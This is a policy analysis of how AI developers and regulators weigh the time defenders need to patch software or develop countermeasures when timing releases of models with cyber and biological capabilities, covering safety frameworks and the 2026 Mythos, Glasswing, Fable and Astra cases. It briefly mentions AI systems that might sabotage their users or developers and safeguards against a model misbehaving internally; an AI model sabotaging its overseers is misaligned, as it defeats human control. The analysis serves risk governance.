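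The software figure covers only the time to install a patch, not the time to find the flaw and write the repair. It also describes one typical deployment, although many organisations have to act. If the selected defenders protect only a fifth of the exposed systems, a 0.53 chance of finishing in time means that, on average, about 11% of all exposed systems will be safe when attackers arrive. Adding more defenders would increase coverage, but each one raises the risk that somebody leaks access to the model. Commey's formula leaves out this risk.

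The lag is another weakness for biology, because AISI measured it on cybersecurity tasks and warns against drawing conclusions about other abilities. Open models might have a longer or shorter lag in biology. But even if attackers needed five years to find a substitute, a six-month window would give a ten-year programme only about a 5% chance of finishing in time, because the window would be too short.

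These figures hold only if defenders know what to work on. A software defender can use the model to search a particular program for flaws, but a vaccine developer needs to know which virus to expect, and an attacker who designs a new one won't reveal it in advance. If nobody knows which agent to prepare for, μ and the chance of success are both close to zero for a vaccine that works against only one agent, however long the window lasts.

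### Adaptation buffers

Helen Toner, a researcher in AI policy, proposes a broader use of the time. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, she calls the period before a dangerous capability becomes widespread an *adaptation buffer*. Once one company has trained a model with a certain ability, the cost of matching it falls quickly, so anyone trying to stop the ability from ever spreading has to watch more and more people, with less and less success. Toner would accept a limited delay and use it to make society harder to attack, which is what *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* means by adaptation.

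Toner counts the buffer from when experts can clearly see that a capability is coming, which may be well before any company releases a model that has it. Developers can therefore lengthen the buffer by delaying the capability's spread or by forecasting the capability earlier. Forecasting matters most where repair is slow. If tests show two years ahead that models will help novices make a known pathogen, governments can start buying countermeasures then, and gain far more time than any developer is likely to give them by holding back a finished model.

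Governments can also choose measures that don't depend on knowing which biological agent to expect. Toner's suggestions include stocks of protective equipment, better disease monitoring, screening of DNA orders and drugs that work against many viruses. Some of these could be ready within months, so a developer's delay could give governments time to put them in place even if it is far too short to develop a vaccine. Toner accepts that the buffer may be too short, or the changes too hard to make, if AI advances very fast.

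Ee and Kraprayoon (2026) warn in *Beyond Glasswing* that defenders can easily waste a buffer. They compare it with China's strict COVID-19 controls, which kept the virus out for about two years. But China's vaccines were weaker than the mRNA ones and too few old people had taken them, so many people died when the government lifted the controls.

Ee and Kraprayoon support *differential access*, a strategy of shaping who can use AI's cyber abilities so that defenders gain more than attackers. This involves both withholding a model from attackers and helping defenders use it, and they think developers and governments have neglected the help for defenders. Project Glasswing gave early access mainly to large technology companies, which already had skilled security staff. A water company or a small hospital might not know how to use the same model.

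They want governments to begin with triage, because nobody can protect everything at once. One approach is to help companies that protect many others, such as cloud providers. Another is to start where a failure would do the most damage, considering how long each service would take to recover. A power grid with good safeguards may be running again within hours, while a damaged water plant could take days to restore. They would also address hardware flaws early, since these are rare but can persist for decades.

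Defenders then need tools that fit their work. A hospital can't give a general-purpose model unrestricted access to its network, because the model might stop the scanners from working. Ee and Kraprayoon cite a US government programme that is spending more than $40 million on automated tools to find and patch flaws in hospital systems, with one team building a digital copy of a hospital's systems for testing. This addresses the step that mattered most in Landolt and colleagues' game, since quicker testing lets defenders release patches sooner without breaking as much.

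The tools also have to reach people who can use them. Ee and Kraprayoon suggest paying engineers to work inside organisations that can't hire their own, and extending the help to allied countries. They think markets are unlikely to do this unaided, because small utilities and hospitals are poor customers for security companies. In July 2026 the White House announced Gold Eagle, a clearing house that reports flaws found with AI to the organisations that need to fix them. Commey observes that the announcement gave no figures on how quickly anyone had fixed them.

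Early access has drawbacks even when defenders use it well. Ee and Kraprayoon acknowledge that it keeps useful models from other people, makes a developer's claims harder to check and divides organisations into those with access and those without. They argue that these drawbacks are worth accepting for some capabilities, but leave open which ones.

Commey would end the period of defender-only access when defenders had achieved certain results, such as tested patches and protected systems, instead of on a set date. This would stop a developer from declaring success just because six months had passed. But defenders have less reason to hurry if the period lasts until they finish, which is the problem Arora, Telang and Xu found with keeping a flaw secret indefinitely. Attackers also won't wait for them to finish. A fixed date with published targets would keep some pressure on defenders. If they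 missed the targets, the developer could extend the period, provided it had evidence that attackers still lacked a substitute for the model.

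## What safety frameworks and laws say about harms that cannot be undone

A developer can make a model's release conditional on defenders first patching certain systems. It can do this case by case or write the condition into its safety policy, where outsiders could check whether the developer kept to it. Large AI companies have published safety policies since 2023, and the European Union and California have since added rules. Several of these documents mention harms that are hard to undo, but mostly to choose which dangers to watch, and hardly ever to decide how capable a model may be or when to release it.

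### OpenAI's five criteria

OpenAI's main policy on severe risks, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), defines severe harm as thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage. OpenAI was still applying version 2, dated 15 April 2025, when it announced a rewrite in August 2026 (Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026)). It doesn't seem to have published the new version by early December.

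OpenAI tracks a capability, meaning it tests major models for it and prepares safeguards, only if the risk meets five criteria. The risk must be plausible, measurable, severe, "net new" and "instantaneous or irremediable". Net new means nobody could cause the same outcome, at the same scale or cost, with tools that predate current AI models, such as tools available in 2021. A harm meets the last criterion if people feel it immediately, or if it is "inevitable due to a lack of feasible measures to remediate". OpenAI says the list was informed by Meta's safety framework, which had used the same phrase two months earlier.

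The last criterion is easy to meet because a harm only has to be immediate or irremediable, not both. An inhaled nerve agent qualifies because it acts within minutes, even where the antidote is close by. A fast computer worm qualifies even if a patch has existed for months. Harms fail the criterion only if they build up slowly and people can still limit them after noticing them. The criterion also gives no timescale for remediation, so OpenAI's definition leaves unclear whether a harm is irremediable if a vaccine is feasible but would take ten years.

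Three areas currently meet all five criteria: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. The last criterion can keep an area off the list, but there is little evidence of how much it has affected the list. OpenAI explicitly cites it only for self-improvement, where it fears rapid, hard-to-track and "potentially irremediable" growth in AI abilities. It demoted nuclear and radiological risks to a research category, mainly because fully studying nuclear weapons requires classified information. It dropped persuasion from the framework, saying that the risks didn't fit the criteria, but not which one they failed. Manipulation that spreads slowly through a society could fail the last criterion, or it could fall short of OpenAI's high bar for severity.

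### Where OpenAI sets its High and Critical levels

OpenAI sets two capability levels for each area it tracks. A High capability significantly increases existing ways of causing severe harm, and a Critical capability creates a new way with no ready precedent. Neither definition includes how long a repair would take.

Even so, the High level is in one respect easier to reach in biology than in cybersecurity. A model is High in biology and chemistry if it gives a novice meaningful help in creating a *known* threat. In cybersecurity, the model has to remove a bottleneck to large-scale operations, for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-protected targets, so helping a novice with a known attack isn't enough.

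These levels could well reflect concern about slow repairs, but they could also reflect concern about severity alone, since a pathogen can kill thousands of people and a break-in rarely does. Chemistry would be a better test of which concern explains them, because the worst chemical poisons act fast and doctors can treat several of them. OpenAI gives chemistry the same levels as biology, with no allowance for antidotes, and concentrates its testing on biology because it considers biological threats potentially more severe.

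OpenAI's Critical level in biology comes closest to depending on remediation. A model reaches that level if it can help an expert develop a highly dangerous new agent, which OpenAI explains could kill millions "with few available societal safeguards". In explaining the Critical level in cybersecurity, OpenAI stresses that new kinds of attack are unpredictable and doesn't mention patches.

The consequences of reaching a level don't depend on how quickly the harm can be repaired either. At the High level, OpenAI requires stronger security and safeguards against misuse before external release in both domains. For cybersecurity, it also requires safeguards against the model itself misbehaving during large-scale internal use. At the Critical level in either domain, OpenAI must halt development until it has specified adequate safeguards.

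OpenAI also promises to contribute to better cyberdefence once a model reaches its High threshold, but to pandemic preparedness only once a model reaches Critical. The biological work needs to start earlier than the cyber work, because countermeasures take years to develop and patches take weeks. OpenAI does not have to show that either effort has achieved anything before it releases a model.

A group of senior staff judges whether the safeguards are sufficient, given the model's capability, the associated risks and the baseline risk from other companies' models. OpenAI can count monitoring as a safeguard if it catches malicious users "within an acceptable time frame". This refers to how long OpenAI takes to detect and stop those users, not how long other people need to patch a hospital's computers or vaccinate a city. OpenAI may also relax its requirements if a rival releases an equally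 dangerous model without comparable safeguards, provided OpenAI says so publicly, stays more protective than the rival and doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk. OpenAI has no similar rule for relaxing its requirements when defenders have fixed the relevant weaknesses, or for tightening them when defenders have fallen behind.

The rewrite may not change this, because OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes plans for better monitoring, alignment and containment during training and deployment, all of which are repairs to the model or its surroundings.

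### Anthropic's and Google DeepMind's thresholds

Anthropic has changed its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) often, and version 3.4 took effect on 8 July 2026. Since a rewrite in February 2026, Anthropic has separated what it will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry. It doesn't promise to follow the industry recommendations unless others do too.

Google DeepMind updated its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) to version 3.1 on 17 April, adding another kind of threshold, the tracked capability level, in some domains. Google DeepMind (2025) says the framework addresses risks in proportion to their severity. The table gives the main thresholds from version 3.0, dated September 2025.

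| Policy and threshold | What the model can do | What the developer then does |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, biology and chemistry, High | Help a novice create a known threat | Strengthens security; adds misuse safeguards before outside release |
| OpenAI, biology and chemistry, Critical | Help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or make a regulated or new biological one without human help | Halts development until it has specified safeguards; supports pandemic preparedness |
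| OpenAI, cyber, High | Automate whole attacks on reasonably hardened targets, or the finding and exploiting of useful flaws | Takes the same steps as for High in biology; adds safeguards for large-scale internal use; supports cyberdefence |
| OpenAI, cyber, Critical | Build zero-day exploits for many hardened critical systems unaided, or plan and carry out novel attacks from a broad goal | Halts development until it has specified safeguards |
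| Anthropic, known chemical or biological weapons | Significantly help people with basic technical training make and use a weapon that could do catastrophic damage | Maintains classifiers, access controls and security |
| Anthropic, new chemical or biological weapons | Replace scarce specialists in developing a weapon that could be as harmful as COVID-19 | Extends those protections to more uses; advises governments on early detection and response |
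| Anthropic, cyber | No threshold | No set response |
| Google DeepMind, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | Help actors with low to medium resources enough to add expected harm on a severe scale | Makes a written safety case before general release |
| Google DeepMind, cyber | Help with high-impact attacks enough to add expected harm on a severe scale | Makes a written safety case before general release |

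Anthropic's response to new weapons comes closest to a plan for remediation. Anthropic commits to identifying the most worrying routes to such a weapon and recommending ways for governments to detect and respond to them early. This could shorten the first step of a response, which took far too long in the DRC's Ebola outbreak. But the policy only requires Anthropic to make and share the recommendations, and doesn't make release depend on whether governments act on them.

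It is surprising that Anthropic's current policy has no cyber threshold, given that the company withheld Mythos Preview from the public. Version 2.2, from May 2025, described a dangerous cyber capability but didn't assign it a risk level. The current policy doesn't explain why it has no threshold. It covers only catastrophic risks, such as existential threats and the destabilisation of global systems, so Anthropic may think that most cyberattacks aren't severe enough to include. Anthropic can still restrict cyber capabilities, as it does with Fable's classifiers, and it has tiers for AI-enabled cyberattacks in a separate compliance document. But the policy doesn't state a level of cyber ability that outsiders could use to judge a release.

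Anthropic uses irreversibility in its threshold for AI systems that might sabotage their users or developers. The threshold applies when a system could plausibly make a later global catastrophe "irreversibly and substantially" more likely. Anthropic adds that irreversible sabotage would generally mean sabotage that nobody noticed.

Google's wording leaves the most room to consider remediation speed, because a careful estimate of expected harm would include how long a fix would take. However, the threshold doesn't require Google's assessors to include this. Outsiders may find it hard to learn whether they did, since *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a review of the April update, finds that the framework still relies on internal judgement with limited external accountability.

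### Time for defenders in the cyber rules

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group that includes these three companies, compared its members' cyber rules in *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026). The paper distinguishes thresholds based on the computing power used in training, on a model's capabilities, on the probability or severity of harm, and on particular harmful outcomes. Most companies use capabilities, which are easier to measure than risk and a better guide to danger than computing power. This choice largely rules out remediation speed, because a capability test gives the same result whether people take a week or a year to patch the flaws the model finds.

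The Frontier Model Forum finds that its members mostly agree on two warning signs: a model lets people with little expertise carry out sophisticated attacks, or it can complete an attack without human help. Members are also supposed to weigh a model's benefits to defenders and update their assumptions as the balance between attack and defence changes. None of this sets a minimum time for patching.

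Meta's thresholds are the only ones on the Forum's list that are defined by outcomes. One of its cyber outcomes is the automated discovery and reliable exploitation of critical zero-days in popular, well-secured software "before defenders can find and patch them". If defenders became faster at finding and patching these flaws, an unchanged model could fall below this threshold.

Meta would find this hard to measure. It links the outcome to flaws that a team of human experts would need at least a month to find, and to a model's ability to find and exploit flaws in real code. Both describe how hard flaws are to discover. Meta doesn't specify how quickly defenders must patch, or whether "patch" means writing the fix or installing it. The choice between those meanings could change the result, because in Qualys's data more than a third of affected instances were still vulnerable four weeks after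 CISA listed the flaw.

Several companies also define dangerous capability as the ability to attack "hardened" or fully patched targets. This is a reasonable way to identify an unusually capable model, but it leaves out much of the harm that slow patching allows. A model that could only turn published patches into exploits might not meet a threshold based on fully patched networks. It could still do great damage to organisations that hadn't installed those patches, and the damage would grow the longer they took.

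### The case against capability thresholds

*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, a University of California, Berkeley paper by Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), makes a broader version of this criticism. It argues that companies focus too much on new and spectacular attacks and may miss gradual improvements in ordinary ones. It also objects to vague words such as "meaningful" and "significant", and to treating a threshold as a line between safety and danger. The same capability may be tolerable in one setting but not in another, depending partly on "the available mitigations".

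Some companies put numbers in their thresholds. Magic, an AI coding company, uses a tenfold fall in the cost of finding new zero-days or breaking critical infrastructure, and xAI defines a catastrophe as more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage. None of the cyber thresholds that Jackson and colleagues collect includes a number for repair time.

They propose replacing fixed cut-offs with estimates from a Bayesian network, a diagram of linked uncertain factors used to calculate how each changes the probability of the others. Their worked example is phishing, but the method also applies easily to patching. Suppose an AI model gives an attacker a 20% chance of building a working exploit within four weeks of a flaw's disclosure. If 35% of business systems are still vulnerable by then, the attacker has a 7% chance of being able to break into a randomly chosen one. The same model, with the same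 scores on capability tests, would give the attacker at least a 14% chance against a randomly chosen industrial controller, because at least 70% of controllers were still vulnerable after 60 days in Wang and colleagues' data.

These figures are based on the assumption that the attacker's success doesn't depend on which systems are unpatched, and they measure break-ins, not damage. Better estimates would need data that companies often lack. Jackson and colleagues accept that capability tests will remain among the most important evidence. A developer also has good practical reasons to want a fixed capability threshold. The developer can run a capability test before release, but the probability of harm depends on attackers and thousands of organisations it doesn't control.

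Many companies judge a new model by how much danger it adds to what existing models already allow. Nobody can recall open weights, so each dangerous open release permanently raises that baseline and makes the next model look less harmful. Jackson and colleagues warn that companies could come to treat intolerable risks as normal in this way. OpenAI partly avoids the problem by measuring how much a model helps novices against a baseline of 2021 tools, and Anthropic defines its threshold for new weapons relative to a world with only the best AI models of 2023.

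### European and Californian rules

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety chapter covers the most capable models and requires developers who sign to always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. They must also look for other systemic risks, and the Code lists characteristics that can help identify them. One is high velocity, meaning that harm may arrive faster than people can mitigate it. Another is that the harm would be difficult or impossible to reverse.

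The Code treats speed and reversibility separately, which is clearer than OpenAI's combined criterion. It also allows for degrees of reversibility, since a harm can count if repairing it would take extraordinary effort. But speed and reversibility mainly help a developer decide whether to add a risk to the four required ones. Developers set their own tiers for judging whether a risk is acceptable, usually by capability, and the Code doesn't require stricter tiers for harms that take longer to repair.

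Reversibility affects deadlines only after an incident. Developers have two days to report that their model was involved in a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and ten days to report that it was involved in a death. Deaths are also irreversible, so the shorter deadline for infrastructure probably reflects the need for a fast response more than the permanence of the harm.

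California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, in force since January 2026, defines catastrophic risk by the size of the harm, which must be death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage or loss, from a single incident. The model must also have contributed in one of several ways, which include giving expert-level help with a chemical or biological weapon and carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight. The definition can therefore cover a poison that a person makes with a model's advice, but it generally doesn't cover a model's cyberattack that a person closely directs.

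The single-incident rule can also miss losses that build up while a flaw remains unpatched. If criminals used one such flaw to steal $5 million from each of 400 firms over a year, they would take $2 billion, but no theft would come near the threshold if each counted as a separate incident. An attack that did $1 billion of damage in a day would meet the financial test even if its victims restored everything within a week.

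OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* explains how the company meets both sets of rules. When OpenAI (2026) announced the document in May, it said the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach. The newer document has a much lower bar for severe harm, giving as an example more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from one incident. NotPetya's $10 billion in damage would exceed that bar but fall far short of the hundreds of billions in the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI's example also leaves out serious injuries, which California counts. The Tokyo sarin attack, with 12 deaths and 54 severe injuries by Byers's count, would meet the Act's numerical test but not OpenAI's example, though OpenAI doesn't present the example as a limit. OpenAI considers the scale and probability of harm and the strength of its safeguards when deciding whether a remaining risk is acceptable,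 but it doesn't list duration separately.

### Where reversibility enters the rules

In the table, "time release" means setting a release date or a period of restricted access according to how long a fix would take.

| Document | Used to choose risks? | Used to set levels? | Used to time release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, version 2 | Yes, as part of one of five criteria | Only in the explanation of Critical in biology | No |
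| OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, May 2026 | No | No | No |
| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, version 3.4 | No general test | For sabotage by AI, but not for weapons | No |
| Google DeepMind's capability thresholds, version 3.0 | No | Not expressly, though expected harm could include it | No |
| Meta's framework, 2025 | Yes, in the same words as OpenAI | One cyber outcome depends on defenders' speed | No |
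| EU Code of Practice, July 2025 | Yes, for risks beyond the required four | No | No, but it shortens one deadline for reporting incidents |
| California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act | No | No | No |

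## Release decisions from 2013 to 2026 that turned on available fixes

None of these documents ties a release date to a repair, but people have sometimes based release decisions on whether a fix was available, even without a written rule. In an early case from medicine, researchers withheld the sequence of a gene.

### A toxin with no known antitoxin, 2013

In October 2013 Jason Barash and Stephen Arnon of the California Department of Public Health reported that bacteria from a baby with botulism made a toxin nobody had described before, which they called type H. Botulinum toxins are the most poisonous substances known, and doctors rely on antitoxin to stop them. The FDA had licensed an antitoxin against all seven known types that March, but existing antitoxins did not neutralise the new toxin in the researchers' tests.

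Researchers who describe a new gene normally put its sequence in a public database. After consulting several US government agencies, Barash, Arnon and their co-authors published their findings about a toxin without its gene sequence, which they planned to release once doctors had an effective treatment. This alerted doctors to the toxin without giving instructions to anyone hoping to make it.

In June 2015 a team led by CDC researchers reported that the toxin was a hybrid of types A and F, and that antitoxin against type A neutralised it completely in tests on mice and nerve cells. The licensed product already included that antitoxin, so doctors had had a treatment all along. The sequence was public by then, because FDA scientists had published the strain's genome in late 2014.

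Withholding the sequence was reasonable given the first results, since the researchers could still publish it later and publication would have been irreversible. But they had badly overestimated the remediation time, and about twenty months passed before anyone published a correction. Secrecy probably slowed the correction, because laboratories without the sequence or the bacteria couldn't easily check the claim. A developer who withholds an AI model because it believes no fix exists could make the same mistake. It can reduce that risk by letting independent experts test existing fixes.

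### Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing, April 2026

Anthropic's release decision about Mythos Preview involved thousands of software weaknesses at once. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic engineers with no security training who asked the model to find a way into a program overnight and had a working exploit by morning. Mythos Preview turned flaws in Firefox into working exploits 181 times, while an earlier model, Opus 4.6, had done so only twice in several hundred attempts.

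When Anthropic announced the model on 7 April, maintainers had fully patched fewer than 1% of the potential flaws it had found. Carlini and colleagues gave that figure to explain why they were withholding details of the flaws. It also suggests that a public release would have been risky, since attackers could have used the model to look for the same unpatched flaws.

Anthropic instead gave the model to about 50 organisations under Project Glasswing. Just Security's *Too Dangerous to Deploy* lists Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google and Microsoft among the founding partners and reports that Anthropic offered $100 million in usage credits.

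Anthropic had two reasons for the restriction. Carlini and colleagues wanted defenders to start securing the most important systems before similar models became widely available. Anthropic also said that no company had safeguards strong enough to prevent serious misuse. Under the first reason, the restriction should last until defenders have fixed enough flaws, while under the second it can end as soon as the safeguards are ready, even if most of the flaws are still open. Anthropic didn't publish a patching target that would have committed it to waiting for the fixes.

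By 22 May the partners had already found more than 10,000 flaws that they or the model rated high or critical. Cloudflare alone had found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious. Anthropic didn't report how many of the 10,000 the partners had fixed. Mozilla is the best-documented success. It fixed 271 flaws in a single version of Firefox, more than ten times as many as it had fixed with Opus 4.6 two versions earlier. But few organisations can repair and update software as easily as Mozilla, so its results are a poor guide to what a hospital or a volunteer project could do.

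On 2 June, Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to the project, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). It estimated that a major attack on most of them could affect more than 100 million people. Anthropic expected many other companies to have similar models within 6 to 12 months, and planned to shift its support from finding flaws to getting them fixed. That shift was sensible because few of the reported flaws had patches.

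Adding partners also carries risk. Just Security reports that at least one group gained unauthorised access to Mythos through one of Anthropic's vendors when the project had only its first partners. The US government reportedly opposed an earlier plan to add 70 organisations. European governments complained of being left out, although they benefit indirectly whenever an American partner fixes software that Europeans use.

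### Bruce Schneier's criticism

The security expert Bruce Schneier, in *On Anthropic's Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing*, called the project "very much a PR play". He wrote that the security company Aisle had found the same flaws with older, cheaper models that anyone could use. If so, withholding Mythos Preview did less to keep the flaws hidden than Anthropic implied, and defenders could have started looking for them sooner.

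Aisle's test was easier than Anthropic's because it gave the models the relevant pieces of code, whereas Mythos Preview had searched whole programs. Schneier also distinguished between finding a flaw and turning it into an attack, and agreed that the new models had become better at turning flaws into attacks. He thought the difference gave defenders an advantage for the time being, because they can fix a flaw once they find it, while attackers also have to exploit it. Aisle's result doesn't refute the case for a head start, because that case depends mostly on exploitation, where Mythos Preview had improved most.

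Schneier's second objection is harder to answer. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, published in June, Schneier (2026) complained that almost none of the flaws had been patched and that there was "something fishy about the data". Anthropic had good reason to keep unpatched flaws secret, but the secrecy meant that outsiders had to trust its account of how dangerous they were. Carlini and colleagues had tried to reduce this problem by publishing digital fingerprints of some findings, so that once a flaw's details come out, anyone can check that Anthropic had them in April. This check proves that a finding existed, but not that it was serious or that anyone has installed the fix.

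### Fable and the wait for safeguards

On 9 June Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public, 63 days after it announced Mythos Preview. That is little more than a third of the 168 days that Landolt and colleagues calculated. Anthropic justified the date by saying its safeguards were "now robust enough for a general release". It did not cite patches.

Anthropic changed its position quickly. On 22 May it wrote that no company had strong enough safeguards, and on 2 June, a week before the launch, it wrote that it had not yet developed them. Anthropic later said that in the month before launch it had doubled the number of people working on the safeguards, so they may have been nearly finished by 2 June. Outsiders can't tell how much the safeguards improved in the last week. Anthropic also wanted to release Fable as soon as it safely could, and accepted very broad safeguards to do so.

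The timing of the release therefore depended on safeguards rather than patches. This can be reasonable, because defenders kept their advantage through Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards. If the safeguards work, an attacker gains little from the public model even where flaws remain open. But patching becomes much more important if the safeguards fail, and most of the serious open-source flaws Anthropic had reported were still unpatched.

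Three days after the launch, the Commerce Department responded to concern about Fable's safeguards with the order that kept the model offline until 1 July. Fortune (2026) reports that the order covered even Anthropic's non-citizen employees. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) adds that it was unclear which of the company's changes had satisfied the department.

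The order also took Mythos 5 away from the defenders the model was meant to help. The government restored access for some US organisations on 26 June, two weeks later, and other partners waited longer. Nobody presented those weeks as time for patching, and they would have been poorly suited to it because defenders had lost their strongest tool. *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment*, by SecureBio, a non-profit organisation that studies biological risks, reports that the department gave Anthropic 90 minutes to comply and can impose the restriction again. SecureBio sees this as improvisation by a government with no settled process for such decisions.

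Anthropic loosened the cyber safeguards in September. According to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, anyone could use the public model to find software flaws, but not to develop exploits for them. Requests to test a network by attacking it, or to look for flaws in compiled programs, still went to a weaker model. This change tested more directly than the June launch whether Anthropic was waiting for patches, because it gave the public part of the ability Anthropic had withheld in April. Anthropic justified the change by its value to defenders. Two months later, maintainers had still patched only about one in eight of the findings Anthropic had reported.

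The September decision is still defensible. Other models could already find many of the same flaws, as Schneier had argued, so continuing to block searches would have held back defenders without doing much to stop attackers. Anthropic kept blocking exploit development, the ability that was hardest to get elsewhere. But it could have made the decision easier to judge by saying how many important systems were still unpatched and why it thought the remaining risk was acceptable.

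### OpenAI's trusted access and the Astra models

OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber programme, which is similar to Anthropic's Project Glasswing, places fewer restrictions on vetted security professionals than on ordinary users. Just Security describes both programmes as attempts to give defenders a head start. Anthropic began by choosing organisations whose software many others depend on, while OpenAI also let individual professionals apply by proving their identity. OpenAI's approach can reach small firms that nobody would have thought to invite, but it depends more on checking applicants properly.

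In late June OpenAI restricted an entire model, GPT-5.6, to vetted partners. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the US government had asked for this limit. As with Fable, government concern about security determined who got the model, and the end of the limit was not tied to any published patching target.

OpenAI later rated two stronger models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, as Critical for cybersecurity, the highest level in its framework. By November, GPT-6.2 Astra was nevertheless available to the public as a hosted model with safeguards. OpenAI's framework allows this because it requires safeguards but not patches.

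On 1 December AISI reported that both models had broken into its hardest simulated company network in every completed run, without human help. GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost was $168. OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol had never succeeded. AISI had switched off the safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup mistake gave the models more initial access than AISI had intended. The result therefore does not measure what a member of the public could do to a well-defended company, but AISI considers it support for the Critical rating.

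In April, Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from the public when it had only just become the first model to beat AISI's small, weakly defended test network. By November, the public could use a much more capable model from OpenAI. The companies had become more willing to rely on safeguards, and competing models had made withholding less useful. Patching had not improved enough in those seven months to explain the difference.

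Defenders can therefore only estimate how long they have to fix their systems. If open models stay four to seven months behind, as AISI found in July, one could match GPT-6.2 Astra between March and June 2027, and its users could remove any safeguards. The lag may be longer for an ability this advanced. But a hospital that needs a year to replace a vulnerable system can't safely assume that OpenAI's safeguards will protect it for that long.

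### Biology in the same releases

Anthropic treated biology more cautiously in the same models. It blocked almost all biology questions when it launched Fable 5, and its tests suggested that the unrestricted model could significantly help someone developing a biological weapon. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (7 August 2026) describes a narrower filter that interrupted users about 85% less often. With it, users could ask about symptoms, laboratory results and basic biology. Requests about virology, toxicology and the design of molecules still went to a weaker model, because Anthropic couldn't reliably distinguish research on a treatment from work on a weapon.

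The table compares the access that Anthropic gave in the two fields.

| Release | Software security | Biology and chemistry |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5, June 2026 | A weaker model answers | A weaker model answers most requests |
| Fable 5.1, September 2026 | The public can find flaws in source code but not build exploits | The public can ask everyday questions, while a weaker model answers research requests |
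| Mythos 5.1, September 2026 | Vetted defenders get fewer restrictions | Vetted life scientists get fewer restrictions |

In September Anthropic treated Claude Opus 5.5 as having reached the lower of the company's two biological thresholds, which covers known weapons. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1 makes the same judgement about that model, and concludes "with some uncertainty" that it fell short of the higher threshold, which covers new weapons.

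In November, Anthropic likewise concluded that Mythos 5.2 hadn't reached the higher threshold. In one exercise, teams used the model to plan difficult research, including work on viruses that infect bacteria. Graders estimated that reproducing the plans without it would have taken 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for plans made with Opus 5.5. But the graders have never rated a plan above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model often exaggerated how new its ideas were. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) agrees with Anthropic's conclusion but doubts that such tests would catch a sudden jump in ability beforehand. He wants Anthropic to say what result would show that a model had reached the threshold.

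Uncertainty about a model's abilities matters more in biology than in software. If Anthropic underestimates a model's ability to find browser flaws, it can restrict the model while Mozilla repairs the browser, but if it makes the same mistake in biology, a vaccine might be years away.

None of these decisions gave biological defenders a time-limited head start. Anthropic chose Glasswing's partners because they had systems to fix. It opened its Life Sciences Verification Program mainly to let researchers do work that the safeguards would otherwise block, such as developing drugs. Some participants may produce countermeasures, but public access doesn't depend on whether they do. According to Anthropic, the first participants had enrolled by September, when Mythos 5.1 was available only to US organisations.

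Anthropic's reasons for this difference were the severity of the harm and the difficulty of telling good requests from bad ones. It did not cite remediation speed, which would justify the difference, since a few months are rarely enough for a vaccine. Just Security considers the Glasswing approach "uniquely effective" for cyber risks because defenders can use the ability to find flaws almost as readily as attackers can. It suggests that other risks may need different responses.

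SecureBio proposes keeping advanced biological capabilities from unverified users by default, under a national standard instead of each company's own rules. It also wants independent experts to test models before release, using tests whose results can be compared across models. SecureBio develops such tests, so it has an interest in the recommendation, but biology does need them. As it points out, an AI model can attack a computer directly, whereas someone who wants to use a pathogen also needs materials, equipment and laboratory skill. This makes it harder to say at what point a model's advice becomes dangerous.

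Even lasting safeguards on one model have limited effect, because attackers may switch to another. Just Security argues that safeguards would have to cover every comparable model, including open Chinese models, which no single company can arrange.

### What happened to attacks

If the head start worked, attackers should have found fewer openings in the software that defenders had repaired. Nobody has published figures that show this directly. Attacks increased overall, and on 24 November the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks by people using AI agents. The attackers combined automated tools with cheap open models or illegally resold access to hosted models. The centre said the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent but not novel, and that good security practice would have prevented nearly all of those it had seen.

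Other countries saw similar trends. Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches through unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, compared with fewer than 200 a month in spring. Many of these breaches are thought to have involved AI, but the count can't show how many. On 5 December the FBI warned that AI-enabled campaigns had been targeting critical infrastructure around the world since at least October.

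The attacks could have risen just as much if Project Glasswing's partners had fixed everything they found, so the rise doesn't show that the project failed. The partners were mostly looking for unknown flaws, while the attacks that the UK centre described mostly succeeded where people had neglected ordinary precautions. Repairing a hidden browser flaw, for example, doesn't protect a company whose staff reuse a stolen password.

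The type of model the attackers used doesn't settle the question either. They may have relied on cheap open models because the restrictions kept them from getting stronger ones, or equally because they didn't need stronger ones, in which case withholding Mythos Preview made little difference to them. Substitutes were improving. When Fable returned on 1 July, Tech Brew's *Anthropic's top models are back* reported that a Chinese model had just matched a top American one on important cybersecurity tests.

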